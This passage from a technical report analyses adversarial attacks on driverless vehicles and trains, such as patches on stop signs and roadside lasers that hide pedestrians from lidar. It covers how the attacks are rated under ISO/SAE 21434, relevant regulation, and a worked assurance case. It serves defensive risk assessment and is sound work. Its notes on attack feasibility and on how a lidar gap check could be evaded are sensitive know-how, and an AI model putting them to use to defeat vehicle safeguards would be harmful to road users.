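8. **Treatment.** The manufacturer can avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. It could avoid the risk by driving only where its map records every stop sign, or reduce it by training the detector on attacked images. It could share the financial risk with an insurer. To retain the risk, it has to justify the decision.

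The justification goes into a cybersecurity case, which ISO/SAE defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are not unreasonable. It is the security counterpart of the safety assurance case.

ISO/SAE also allows a manufacturer to set requirements for the environment in which the vehicle operates. One such requirement could be that nobody puts stickers on traffic signs, but the manufacturer can't enforce it, so it would remain an assumption.

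### Turning effort into points

The most detailed way to rate feasibility uses five factors. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that these factors measure the effort a successful attack takes. One factor, elapsed time, includes the time to both find the weakness and exploit it. According to the manual for No Magic's engineering software, each factor has levels with points based on ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating IT security, and the software adds up the points.

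These are the points that engineers usually quote from the examples in ISO/SAE 21434's annex:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
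| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

More points mean more effort and therefore lower feasibility. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Suppose someone wants to hide a stop sign from a particular production car without access to its software, as Wang and colleagues did with one of their four cars. This would probably take an expert (6 points) up to a month (4). The attacker needs no confidential knowledge (0), because they can work with public detectors and rent the car to test the results. The sign is accessible day and night on a public street, but the attacker has to avoid being noticed (1). They need only an ordinary computer and a printer (0). The total is 11, which means high feasibility.

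In the second case, someone at the roadside wants to use a laser to hide a pedestrian from a moving car. Sato and colleagues achieved this on a test road with commercial lidars. Developing such an attack for the first time plausibly takes more than six months (19) and several experts in fields such as optics and electronics (8). The lidars are on sale, so the attacker can study one without confidential information (0). The attacker needs a clear line of sight on a straight, flat road while a pedestrian is in the right place (4), and purpose-built equipment (7). The total is 38, far into the "very low" range.

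The example matrix gives the patch a risk of 5 and the laser a risk of 2, although the impact is severe in both cases. In the experiments, the laser worked far more reliably than the patches did against production cars, but the patch gets the higher rating because an attacker can easily keep trying patterns.

### How publication changes the rating

Only the first attacker has to invent the method. The table compares the two original ratings with what a later attacker would need. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which someone sells a finished laser device.

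| Factor | Patch, developed from scratch | Patch, working pattern published | Laser, developed from scratch | Laser, rebuilt from papers | Laser, sold as a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 0 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 1 | 38 | 21 | 9 |
| Feasibility | High | High | Very low | Low | High |
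| Risk, severe impact | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The laser's risk rises from 2 to 5 although the car has not changed. A manufacturer that retained the risk because the attack was too difficult would lose that justification, possibly years after selling the car.

The patch was already in the highest category, so publication doesn't change its risk value. But a layman with a printer could now carry out an attack that used to take an expert a month, and four levels are too coarse to show this large practical difference. However, the published pattern may stop working after a software update, and the next attacker would then have to start again.

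UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers in countries that apply it to keep their risk assessments current and to check whether their protective measures still work against new threats.

### Why two analysts can disagree

Elapsed time affects the result most. An attack that takes a month scores 4 points and one that takes six months scores 17, a difference as wide as the whole "high" category. If a second analyst estimates that finding a working patch would take six months rather than one, the total rises from 11 to 24, feasibility falls from high to low, and the risk falls from 5 to 3. Both estimates are defensible, because only one of the two cars that Wang and colleagues tested with stop signs was vulnerable.

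A small change in one score can raise or lower the feasibility rating for the laser rebuilt from papers. If a proficient engineer can do the expert's work, the total is 18 and feasibility is medium. If the analyst rates the window of opportunity as difficult instead of moderate, the total is 27 and feasibility is very low.

Analysts may also choose different methods. ISO/SAE 21434 permits a simpler one that rates an attack's feasibility by how close the attacker has to get. Network attacks rate high and attacks that require physical access rate very low. This makes sense for hacking, since an attacker on the internet can reach many cars at once, but it doesn't fit well when the attack takes place on the street in front of the vehicle. An analyst who counts a sticker as a physical attack would rate it very low, even though the points give it a high rating. Another analyst could object that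 the attacker never needs access to the car.

Under Regulation 155, the approval authority tests samples of the manufacturer's security measures and focuses on the risks that the manufacturer has rated as high. A manufacturer that rates sticker attacks as low risk is therefore less likely to face a test with stickers. However, authorities must share their methods and criteria through a common database, which may at least make their own judgements more alike.

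A manufacturer can replace part of the guesswork with a penetration test, in which its own engineers or hired ones imitate a real attack. It could give an expert a month, a printer and one of its cars. If the expert finds a pattern that fools the car in nine days, the longer estimate of the time needed was wrong. If the expert finds none in the month, that is weaker evidence for the estimate, because another expert might succeed.

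### Which rules mention sensor manipulation

The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Rule | Legal force | Sensor manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity | In force where countries apply it, including the EU | Sensor interference named, stickers at most implied |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Approved by vote, not yet in force | At least implied |
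| EU type approval for automated driving | In force | Implied through Regulation 155 |
| EU AI Act | Mostly not directly applicable to vehicles | Adversarial examples named |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | At least implied |
| US federal vehicle safety standards | In force | Absent |
| US federal cybersecurity guidance | Voluntary | Named |

### UN Regulation 155

Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a new type of vehicle. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its security management, valid for at most three years, and must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment of the vehicle type.

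The definition of cybersecurity seems to exclude the sticker, because it refers to "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". The annex on threats is broader and includes an entry on interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors". A laser aimed at a lidar fits this entry fairly well, although "short range wireless" may also apply to the sensors.

Another entry covers manipulation of the information that a sensor collects. UNECE's example is a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox. The magnet changes what the sensor measures without damaging it, as a sticker does with a camera. But this entry comes under physical manipulation of systems, and the magnet is beside the sensor, whereas the sticker may be 30 metres down the road. A manufacturer could therefore argue either that the entry covers stickers or that it doesn't.

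The protective measures that the annex assigns to these entries would not stop a laser beam or a printed pattern. For interference with sensors, the annex requires security controls on systems with remote access. For physical manipulation, it requires measures against unauthorised access. Comparing data from different sources would be more useful, but the annex lists this measure only next to a threat about tampering with the vehicle's monitoring systems.

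Two general duties partly make up for this. The manufacturer has to consider any relevant risk beyond those in the annex, and it has to replace any unsuitable listed measure with one that works. A manufacturer that knows the research would struggle to justify leaving out sticker attacks, but an authority that only checks the annex line by line might not notice the omission.

Regulation 155 also requires manufacturers to detect attacks, provide data for investigating them, and report on their monitoring at least once a year. If these duties cover attacks on sensors, the authority would learn of attempts that caused no crash, which do not appear in US crash reports.

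Countries are still working on amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), the United Kingdom proposed new annex entries on risks to operators in April 2026. The summary lists false messages, malicious code and unauthorised access, but not manipulation of what cameras or lidars measure. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's cybersecurity group later decided the British proposal on remote operation needed more work. The group also plans to review the cybersecurity provisions of the new rules on automated driving.

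### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports their approval in that vote, but the regulation is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned of the draft on 30 July, under the provisional number 185. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot become law before the end of January 2027.

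The regulation relies less on fixed tests than most vehicle rules do. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it gives more weight to the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) also describes a safety case as central to the approach. This approach is useful for deliberate attacks, which no fixed list of tests can cover, because an assessor can ask how the safety case deals with them.

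*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, reports that an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and must prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries. It describes the GTR's cybersecurity provisions as consistent with Regulation 155.

After almost ten years of published experiments, a manufacturer can hardly call a sticker on a stop sign unforeseeable. Most drivers would recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it and stop, so a vehicle that drives on has performed worse than a competent human. The same is true of a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian because of an infrared laser, since the laser doesn't hide the pedestrian from a human driver. It is unclear how strictly authorities will apply this comparison with human drivers to rare attacks.

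The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation for countries such as the United States that do not use the UN's approval system. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it into national law. If a country decides it can't, it has to explain why in writing.

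### European Union law

Regulation 155 has been compulsory for all new cars in the EU since July 2024. The EU also has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, under which authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept and test the vehicle. Vehicles approved under these rules must also meet Regulation 155, so the uncertainty about stickers applies to them too.

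The EU AI Act of 2024 is much clearer. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate measures against several kinds of attack, and it names adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a patch on a stop sign.

However, Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars. The Act exempts a group of products that already have their own approval laws, including motor vehicles, from most of its requirements. The European Commission still has to take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI that serves as a safety component. The wording on adversarial examples could therefore apply to car makers through future vehicle rules, but a car maker does not break the Act today if its detector fails to withstand an adversarial patch.

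### The United States and UL 4600

The United States does not require government approval of new vehicle types. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA has examined how 81 of these standards could apply to automated vehicles, but none of the standards sets requirements for cybersecurity or for resisting manipulated signs.

NHTSA's voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance is more explicit than any of the binding rules. It advises manufacturers to consider modified road signs, lidar jamming and spoofing, camera blinding, and false detections by machine learning. A manufacturer can ignore this advice without breaking a rule, but NHTSA can still seek a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect. The manufacturer would then find it hard to argue that it could not have known about a weakness the guidance had warned of.

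Many developers also refer to UL 4600, a voluntary standard for judging the safety case of an autonomous product. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard provides criteria for an acceptable safety case but no process for building one. The paper's own proposal requires the argument to cover the hazards a system poses and how the manufacturer manages them, and suggests searching for defeaters. An assessor who follows this approach could raise the patch as a defeater, but if nobody does, the safety case could look complete without mentioning attackers.

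US states decide whether driverless vehicles may use their roads, and their conditions vary. California's 2018 rules required manufacturers to certify that driverless vehicles could detect and respond to cyber-attacks, unauthorised intrusions, and false messages or commands. A spoofed lidar pulse might count as a false message, but a sticker almost certainly wouldn't. A manufacturer could therefore have certified its cars without testing them against stickers.

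## Arguing that attacks are absent, from driverless trains to road traffic

A manufacturer that can show that nobody will attack its vehicles can leave patches and lasers out of its tests, so claiming that attacks are absent requires less testing than claiming that they are bounded. The clearest published example of an argument for absence concerns a driverless train. Schnitzer and colleagues, from Siemens, the Technical University of Munich and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, published it in December 2024 to illustrate the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, a method for building assurance cases.

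### How the Landscape method works

In this method, a safety concern is an underlying problem specific to AI that may make a system less safe, such as inaccurate labels in the training data or a lack of robustness. The example system, from the German research project safe.trAIn, is the track detector of a driverless regional train. The detector marks every pixel of a camera image as track or not track, so that other software can work out whether an object is on the track or beside it.

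The method has four steps:

1. Experts in AI, safety and railways list the concerns that apply to the system. They start from published lists and drop whatever is irrelevant, for example problems with synthetic data if the developers used none.
2. They break each concern down into goals for the specific use. Coping with fog is a goal for a regional train but not for a vehicle inside a factory.
3. They write at least one verifiable requirement for each goal, which an assessor must be able to answer with yes or no.
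4. The developers measure whether the system meets each requirement and improve it until it does.

For natural disturbances such as rain, dust on the lens and sensor noise, the requirement is a number:

PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i

Dᵢ is a set of test images showing condition i, and vᵢ is a threshold that the experts fix in advance. PI is the performance indicator, here the average overlap between the pixels the detector marks as track and the actual track pixels. If the overlap in heavy rain falls below the threshold, the detector fails and the developers have to improve it.

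### A goal that a document can meet

For deliberate attacks, goal G3.1 is to argue that robustness against adversarial attacks is not relevant to this train. The matching requirement, VR3.1, calls for a written argument, approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and the domain, but does not require the detector to pass any test. (Read literally, VR3.1 requires an explanation of why "the absence of adversarial robustness is not required", which can't be the intended meaning.)

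For most concerns in the Landscape, absence means that the developers have a weakness under control. Under G3.1, the detector may still have the weakness, and the argument is that nobody will exploit it. Schnitzer and colleagues give two reasons. The system's risk analysis rated the likelihood that someone would create adversarial examples to hijack the train as negligible, and academics still dispute whether testing and hardening a model against such attacks is worth the effort.

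The first reason is the right kind for an absence claim, but the paper doesn't explain how the risk analysis reached its result, and it gives no figure or list of possible attackers. These omissions are understandable in a paper meant only to illustrate a method on a few concerns, but an assessor would need to see the analysis.

VR3.1 is also a weak check on the argument. To guard against poor design choices, the same paper proposes approval by a stated number of independent experts. VR3.1 requires neither a stated number nor independence, and a team with no knowledge of security could approve the claim that there will be no attackers.

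### What the source for the second reason supports

On the academic dispute, the paper cites *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which examined defensive distillation. This defence hardens a network by training it a second time on its own graded outputs instead of plain labels. It had cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner built three stronger attacks, which succeeded on 100% of the images they tried.

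This supports the second reason's doubts about hardening, because a manufacturer that had hardened its detector with this method would have gained almost nothing. It doesn't support the doubts about testing, since only better tests exposed the failure. Carlini and Wagner advise designers to try the new attacks on any defence before they trust it. They also call attacks on self-driving cars "not an unrealistic attack".

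The doubts about hardening are also dated. By changing the training, Saxena and colleagues could certify most of their traffic sign images against small patches, and nothing comparable existed in 2016.

Even if the second reason were well sourced, it couldn't support the claim that attacks are absent, because it has no bearing on whether anyone will attack. If hardening really were useless, each attack would be more likely to succeed, so the claim that none will occur would need stronger support. The case for the train therefore depends entirely on the risk analysis.

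### What safe.trAIn found later

The project ended on 31 March 2025, according to the final report by Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), in *Safe.trAIn*. A paper on its results by Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, lists 22 safety concerns. The project could not show that it had four of them under control: the gap between synthetic and real images, unreliability in corner cases, the model's uncertainty, and drift in the data over time. The paper counts robustness among the concerns that existing tests can settle. It doesn't mention deliberate attacks, so it adds no detail to the reasoning behind G3.1.

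Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* reports that the Landscape method went into the project's safety case and that partners from the TÜV inspection companies prepared a conceptual assessment. The train was a concept, and according to DIN, the German standards institute, the project validated it in a virtual test field. No such train carried passengers, so there is no operating record to check the risk analysis against.

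The project's safety target at least makes it possible to work out how rare "negligible" has to be. The target is to be as good as a human driver overall, and Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, translates this into missing no more than 1% of the obstacles and people on the track. That is enough because regional trains rarely meet any. Suppose a fleet of 100 trains meets 20 obstacles a year:

missed obstacles = 20 × 1% = 0.2 a year

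An attacker changes both factors by putting an obstacle on the track and making it hard to detect. If such an attack works 80% of the time, one attempt every four years adds another 0.25 × 80% = 0.2 missed obstacles a year and doubles the total. Under these assumptions, attacks would have to be far rarer than one every four years across the whole fleet to count as negligible.

We cannot assume that track detectors are hard to fool. In *Robustness Evaluation of Rail Track Detection Models Under Natural and Adversarial Disturbances*, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attacked such models without using their internals. Combined with simulated rain, snow or fog, the stronger of their two attacks reduced the share of tracks that the models found by 90% on average, and the weaker one by 62%. These figures combine the effects of the attack and the weather, and a person at the trackside would have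 to achieve the effect with a real object or light. Even so, the results don't support a claim that the models would withstand an attacker.

### "No adversarial attacks without an adversary"

Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, puts the absence argument in a general form. This master's thesis from ETH Zurich, which appeared online in 2024, develops a certification framework around a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. The argument runs as follows:

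1. Developers train and test a model on the assumption that all images, including later ones, are independent draws from one distribution.
2. An adversarial example violates this assumption, because someone has constructed it to make the model fail.
3. Ordinary images will therefore contain adversarial examples never or only with minimal likelihood.
4. So a system that faces no adversary needs no defence against them.

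This argument is convincing for optimised patches, because almost nobody will print a working one by accident. It is less convincing for repeating patterns and reflections, which can also mislead sensors when nobody intends it. A manufacturer that ignored them because it expected no attacker would miss faults that ordinary traffic can trigger.

The larger difficulty is that the conclusion assumes there is no adversary, and the manufacturer still has to show that there is none. Valentin doesn't claim in general that adversaries are absent, and writes that the possibility of attacks must not be completely ignored.

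If an adversary does exist, the thesis recommends hiding the model's internals, restricting access to the training data and keeping people away from the sensor. Its overview leaves one case open, in which an attacker can run the model as often as they like and can also change objects in the world. The thesis calls this attack feasible and very hard to prevent.

An airport can prevent many attacks on perception, because strangers can't easily get hold of an airliner's landing system or put up a poster beside a runway. On a road, an attacker can rent the targeted car model and test patterns on it. Wang and colleagues succeeded this way without access to the car's internals.

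### Do researchers assume unrealistic attackers?

A manufacturer might reply that real attackers have better options than the ones in research papers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make this case best, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They reviewed papers that defend models against tiny changes to an image. Most of these papers assume that the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would face such a restriction and found no compelling example. Spammers and video pirates make large, obvious changes because nothing stops them.

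Their main example is the stop sign. Signs fall over in the wind, and someone who wants cars to miss one can also put a bag over it or knock it down. Neither attack takes any knowledge of machine learning, and both work in any light, from any angle and against every model.

This is a good reason to expect fewer patches than the number of papers about them suggests. It fits the public record so far, in which people stop robotaxis with traffic cones. But it is a poor argument that attacks are absent, because Gilmer and colleagues conclude that real attackers have more options than researchers assume. An attacker who covers a sign with a bag instead of using a patch has still hidden the sign, and the car may still drive into the intersection.

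They advise that cars must safely handle missing signs and pedestrians with road signs printed on their shirts, whether or not anyone attacks. A car that can do this is also better protected against hiding and appearing attacks. This would be evidence that the harm is bounded, but not that nobody will attack.

For some attackers, a bag over a stop sign is no substitute for a pattern that only a detector misreads. The bag endangers everyone, and human drivers will notice and report it. The pattern leaves human drivers unaffected, can stay up for longer, and makes the crash look like the car's own mistake. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may value deniability and a longer time before discovery. Somebody who wants to discredit a robotaxi company, or profit from a fall in its share price, would value both.

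### Who can reach the scene

The judgement about the train depends on conditions that may not hold elsewhere, and access is the most obvious one. Road signs, kerbs and bridges are open to everyone, and pedestrians stand within a metre or two of passing cars. A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

attacks per year = people with access × share of them who attack in a given year

Suppose one person in a million would try an attack in a given year. That would mean one attack in about 3,300 years at a depot where 300 people work, and one a year in a city of a million people. The one-in-a-million share is invented, but the ratio between the two rates stays the same for any share, as long as it is the same in both places.

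The proportion of people who would attack may well be different among staff, who know the vehicles and can have grievances against the company. If one employee in 10,000 would try, the depot can expect an attack every 33 years, and a company with 50 such depots can expect three every two years. A fence greatly reduces the number of possible attackers, but it does not exclude employees, who know the most about the vehicles.

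Open railway lines don't even have a fence. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) notes that conventional railways have level crossings, open platforms and stretches where trains share the street with other traffic. For the safe.trAIn project, Zeller lists trespassers and playing children among the people the train has to detect on the track. The project therefore expected strangers on the line but judged it negligibly likely that one of them would bring an adversarial pattern. That may be true, but the argument then has to rest on what these people want and are able to do, because the railway can't reliably keep them out.

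### Motives on the railway

German railways suffered a good deal of deliberate damage in 2026. Arson and cable theft caused some 220,000 minutes of delay, according to Jutarnji list's *Nezapamćen broj sabotaža u Njemačkoj* (2026). Atlantico's *Le réseau ferroviaire allemand pris pour cible* (2026) reports that investigators attribute several incidents to left-wing extremists. TVP World's *Germany* describes suspected sabotage that halted trains near Stuttgart. In August, police investigated a possibly explosive object on the tracks in Treuchtlingen, Bavaria, according to Daily Maverick's *German police say probe of suspected explosive device on rail tracks underway* (2026).

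None of these reports concerns an attack on perception, and cable thieves steal for the copper rather than to cause a collision. But given these reports, one can no longer argue that nobody would want to harm a railway. Schnitzer and colleagues wrote before these events, and a risk analysis from 2024 would need reviewing.

The same reports also support the argument for trains. Bahnblogstelle's *Steine auf Schienen* (2026) covers a police investigation into stones that somebody had laid on the rails in Thuringia. A stone costs nothing and works on trains with and without drivers, so a saboteur has little reason to spend weeks designing a pattern to fool a track detector. As long as crude methods remain this easy, attacks on perception may stay very rare on railways, even though other attacks are common.

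Attacks in road traffic have a wider range of motives. Besides hostility to the company, these include pranks, quarrels with a passenger or neighbour, and fraud. A driver could follow a robotaxi closely, have an accomplice make it brake for a false obstacle, and claim for the collision damage. Fraud is a speculative motive, but it would require a fault that looks accidental, which stones and cones can't produce.

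### One model in every vehicle

A pattern is more useful to an attacker if it works on many vehicles. Xue, Li and Hu (2026) note that researchers usually make a patch for a single model and that it transfers poorly to others, although they propose an attack designed to transfer better. Poor transfer protects one company's cars from a pattern made for another's, but it does not protect the rest of a fleet from a pattern that works on one of its cars.

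*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives an early list of safety concerns, on which the Landscape method builds. The Bosch engineers who wrote it consider patches especially important for road vehicles, because an attacker can change the surroundings without breaking into the vehicle. They argue that such attacks scale considerably better than changing the sensor data inside a car. For example, one poster at a busy junction can affect every car of the fleet that passes.

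Trains share this weakness on a smaller scale. An operator may run only a few dozen trains of one type, but each passes the same point at a published time, with its camera always at the same height and on the same path. The viewing angle would vary much less for an attacker at the trackside than for one at the roadside.

### Cost, traces and braking distance

A printed pattern that works is as cheap to use on a railway as on a road, so the two differ less in the cost of an attack than in how likely it is to be investigated. A car that brakes briefly for a false obstacle continues its journey, often without anyone investigating, so the attacker has a fair chance of remaining unknown. A train that stops on an open line holds up the trains behind it, so somebody will want to know why. That should deter some people and would bring more attacks to light, which strengthens a claim that attacks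 are absent when it is based on past records.

The train has two further advantages. Its permission to run comes from the signalling and train control system, so an attacker can't release it by altering a sign in front of the camera. And because trains take so long to stop, an attack on obstacle detection often changes less than it would on a road. At 120 km/h and with a steady deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the braking distance is

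(33.3 m/s)² / (2 × 1 m/s²) ≈ 555 m

An object that far away covers few pixels, and a human driver would often fail to stop in time too. A car at 50 km/h can brake to a stop in only 10 to 15 metres, so it would usually have stopped for a pedestrian if an attacker had not hidden them.

The conclusion that attacks are absent is reasonable for the train, though the published reasons don't establish it. Saboteurs have easier methods, the camera controls less than it does in a car, and investigators are likely to look into a failure. Most of these points don't apply to cars in a city, where the camera also reads signs, the braking distance is short and many more people come close.

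### Five settings compared

An absence claim has to name a place, because the evidence for it differs so much from one place to another:

| Setting | Who can reach the scene | Evidence that would support absence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced depot | Staff and contractors | Entry records, an intact fence, no line of sight from outside | A hostile insider, or a laser on neighbouring land |
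| Mine | Workers and visitors | Guarded entrances and a long distance to public land | A bitter dispute over automation, or a haul route beyond the fence |
| Private test road | The test team and its guests | A list of those present and an inspection before each run | Opening the road to others, or using the claim for public roads |
| Motorway | People in other vehicles, on bridges and on nearby land | Frequent inspection of signs and bridges, and logs that would reveal an attack | A pattern on a lorry, or a laser on a bridge |
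| City street | Everyone | Logs that would reveal an attack, for one kind of attack and a limited period | One confirmed attack, or a working pattern online |

The argument that attacks are absent is strongest in the depot, but it holds only while the vehicle stays inside. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital railways, describes the AutomatedTrain project, which is fitting two prototype trains for driverless shunting and stabling. Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* explains that the train also drives itself from the depot to the station where its service begins. An argument based on the depot's fence covers only the first part of that journey, so the rest needs the weaker argument for open lines.

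A mine's owner controls the entrances and can search vehicles, and outsiders may have to travel a long way to reach it. The most plausible attacker is therefore someone who works there, perhaps a driver about to lose their job to the automated lorries. Entry records wouldn't prevent an attack by a worker, but they could help narrow down the suspects. The mine could strengthen its claim that attacks are absent by having two people inspect the haul road and by recording who was near it when a lorry braked without cause.

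Attacks are almost trivially absent from a private test road, apart from those that the researchers carry out themselves. A manufacturer might drive a million kilometres on such roads without an attack and wrongly cite them as evidence about public roads, where the people are different.

Motorways are exposed to attacks even though pedestrians may not enter and a sticker on a sign is in view for only a few seconds. Ma and colleagues' false signs would fit on the back of a lorry, which can stay in front of the same car for an hour. The roadside laser that Sato and colleagues built needs a straight, flat road, as motorways mostly are. Inspectors checking road signs would find stickers, but not a false sign on a lorry or a roadside laser.

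Protesters have already blocked robotaxis' cameras with cones, so a manufacturer cannot claim that a city is free of every kind of attack. It could still claim that one particular kind is absent. For example, it could argue that nobody will use a tracking laser to hide pedestrians in the next six months, because building the equipment takes several specialists and the fleet's logs contain no sign of an attempt. Staged attacks would have to have shown that the logs reliably record such attempts. The logs cover only the past, so the argument needs an expiry date. It should expire sooner if someone sells a finished device, the fleet grows several times larger or the service moves to a new city.

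Manufacturers cannot make such an argument for stickers and posters. A stranger can put one up in a minute, and the manufacturer cannot know whether someone has already found a pattern that works on its cars.

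## Arguing that the harm from attacks is bounded, with a worked assurance case

A company that runs robotaxis in a city cannot claim that nobody will attack them, so it has to show that an attack would do little harm. The example assurance case in this section covers one hypothetical robotaxi and one attack, a roadside laser that hides a pedestrian from the lidar. Figures without a named source are assumptions.

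### The vehicle, the attacker and the claims

The robotaxi drives at up to 50 km/h on city streets, day and night. It has one lidar on the roof, a radar and several cameras. The cameras have their own pedestrian detector, which works without lidar data.

The attacker stands at the roadside with a device like the one Sato and colleagues built, which tracks one lidar and hides everything in a window about 20 degrees wide. The attacker can buy the same lidar to practise on, and can choose the street, the hour and the weather. They attack one lidar at a time, do not attack the cameras and have no access to the vehicle's computers.

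The top claim is that, within the stated threat model, manipulation of camera or lidar adds no unreasonable risk. Five subclaims support it:

1. The list of threats is justified and current.
2. Each attack on the list is infeasible, or the vehicle resists it or detects it in time.
3. A channel that the attack does not reach (here, the cameras) finds the pedestrian before the car is too close to stop.
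4. The fallback, meaning what the vehicle does when it suspects an attack, is itself safe.
5. Monitoring of the fleet would expose a false assumption.

A full case would work through subclaims 2 to 4 again for every other attack on the list.

### Where the car has to find the pedestrian

Suppose the pedestrian is standing in the robotaxi's lane. The car needs

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

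where v is its speed, t is the delay between the pedestrian appearing in the sensor data and the brakes taking hold, and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², this gives

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres

The cameras therefore have to find the pedestrian at least 23 metres away. The same physics gives the speed at which the car hits the pedestrian if they find them later:

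| Distance at which the cameras find the pedestrian | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 23 m | The car just stops in time |
| 20 m | 22 km/h |
| 15 m | 35 km/h |
| 10 m | 45 km/h |

The car covers the 8 metres between the first and third rows in about 0.6 seconds, so a short delay is enough to turn a stop into a serious collision.

The 23-metre stopping distance is for a dry road. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the distance grows to 31 metres. An attacker may also be able to lengthen the delay, since *SoK* lists spoofing attacks that slow down lidar detection. If such an attack delayed the whole system by another half second, the car would need 30 metres to stop on a dry road. The manufacturer therefore has to measure the delay during an attack as well as in ordinary driving. Lower speeds shorten the stopping distance considerably, to only 10 metres at 30 km/h on a dry road without the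 extra delay.

### Subclaim 1: the threat list

The evidence for the threat list is a threat analysis, a regular search of new research, and a record of which attacks the analysts left out and why. This evidence is fairly weak because nobody can prove that such a list is complete. Before Yahia and colleagues published their mirror attacks in September 2025, work on lidar spoofing had mostly dealt with attackers who send out light or tamper with electronics, so a list drawn from that work would not have included mirrors.

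The list stays useful longer if analysts sort it by what happens to the data (points vanish, points appear, positions shift, data arrives late) rather than by the attacker's equipment. A mirror that hides a traffic cone then falls under "points vanish", as does a laser that removes points.

But the analysts still have to check each new attack against the other subclaims. A mirror in front of a pedestrian has the same effect on the lidar as the laser, but it also blocks the cameras' view, while the laser leaves the camera images intact. Subclaim 3 would therefore fail for the mirror, which is a defeater for any assurance case that treats all removal attacks alike.

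### Subclaim 2: infeasible, resisted or detected in time

The laser attack is difficult but feasible, since Sato and colleagues have carried it out on a test road. The manufacturer also cannot rely on the lidar to resist it, because the attack worked against lidars with random timing and lidars with pulse fingerprints. The assurance case therefore has to rely on detecting the attack.

*You Can't See Me* (2022) tested two ways to detect an earlier removal attack. That attack moved an object's points so close to the lidar that the software discarded them, which left an empty wedge in the scan. One check compared the shadows in the point cloud with the shadows that the detected objects should cast. It caught 91.2% of the attacks but raised an alarm in 17.5% of untouched scenes, too many for the check to be useful on its own. The other check looked for gaps more than one degree wide. It caught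 every attack, including those in 611 scenes recorded with a real laser, and raised a false alarm in only 0.02% of about 7,480 ordinary scenes.

Even 0.02% amounts to about seven false alarms an hour for a lidar scanning ten times a second. The estimate is also rough because it is based on one or two scenes.

The more serious defeater is an attacker who adapts. Rapid fire scatters a pedestrian's points to random distances and leaves no empty wedge, so a check for gaps could miss the attack. Ferreira and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to fool general-purpose monitors and recommend monitors designed for them. Sato and colleagues think scattered points should be easy to detect, but the evidence for subclaim 2 is weak until the manufacturer tests this against people who know how the check works.

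An alarm is useful even if it doesn't reveal where the pedestrian is, because the car can slow down. Slowing gently from 50 to 30 km/h, at 2 m/s² and with the same half-second delay, takes about 38 metres. If the alarm comes at least 48 metres before the pedestrian, the car reaches 30 km/h with at least 10 metres to go. The cameras can then detect the pedestrian as late as 10 metres away, instead of 23 metres.

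### Subclaim 3: the cameras find the pedestrian

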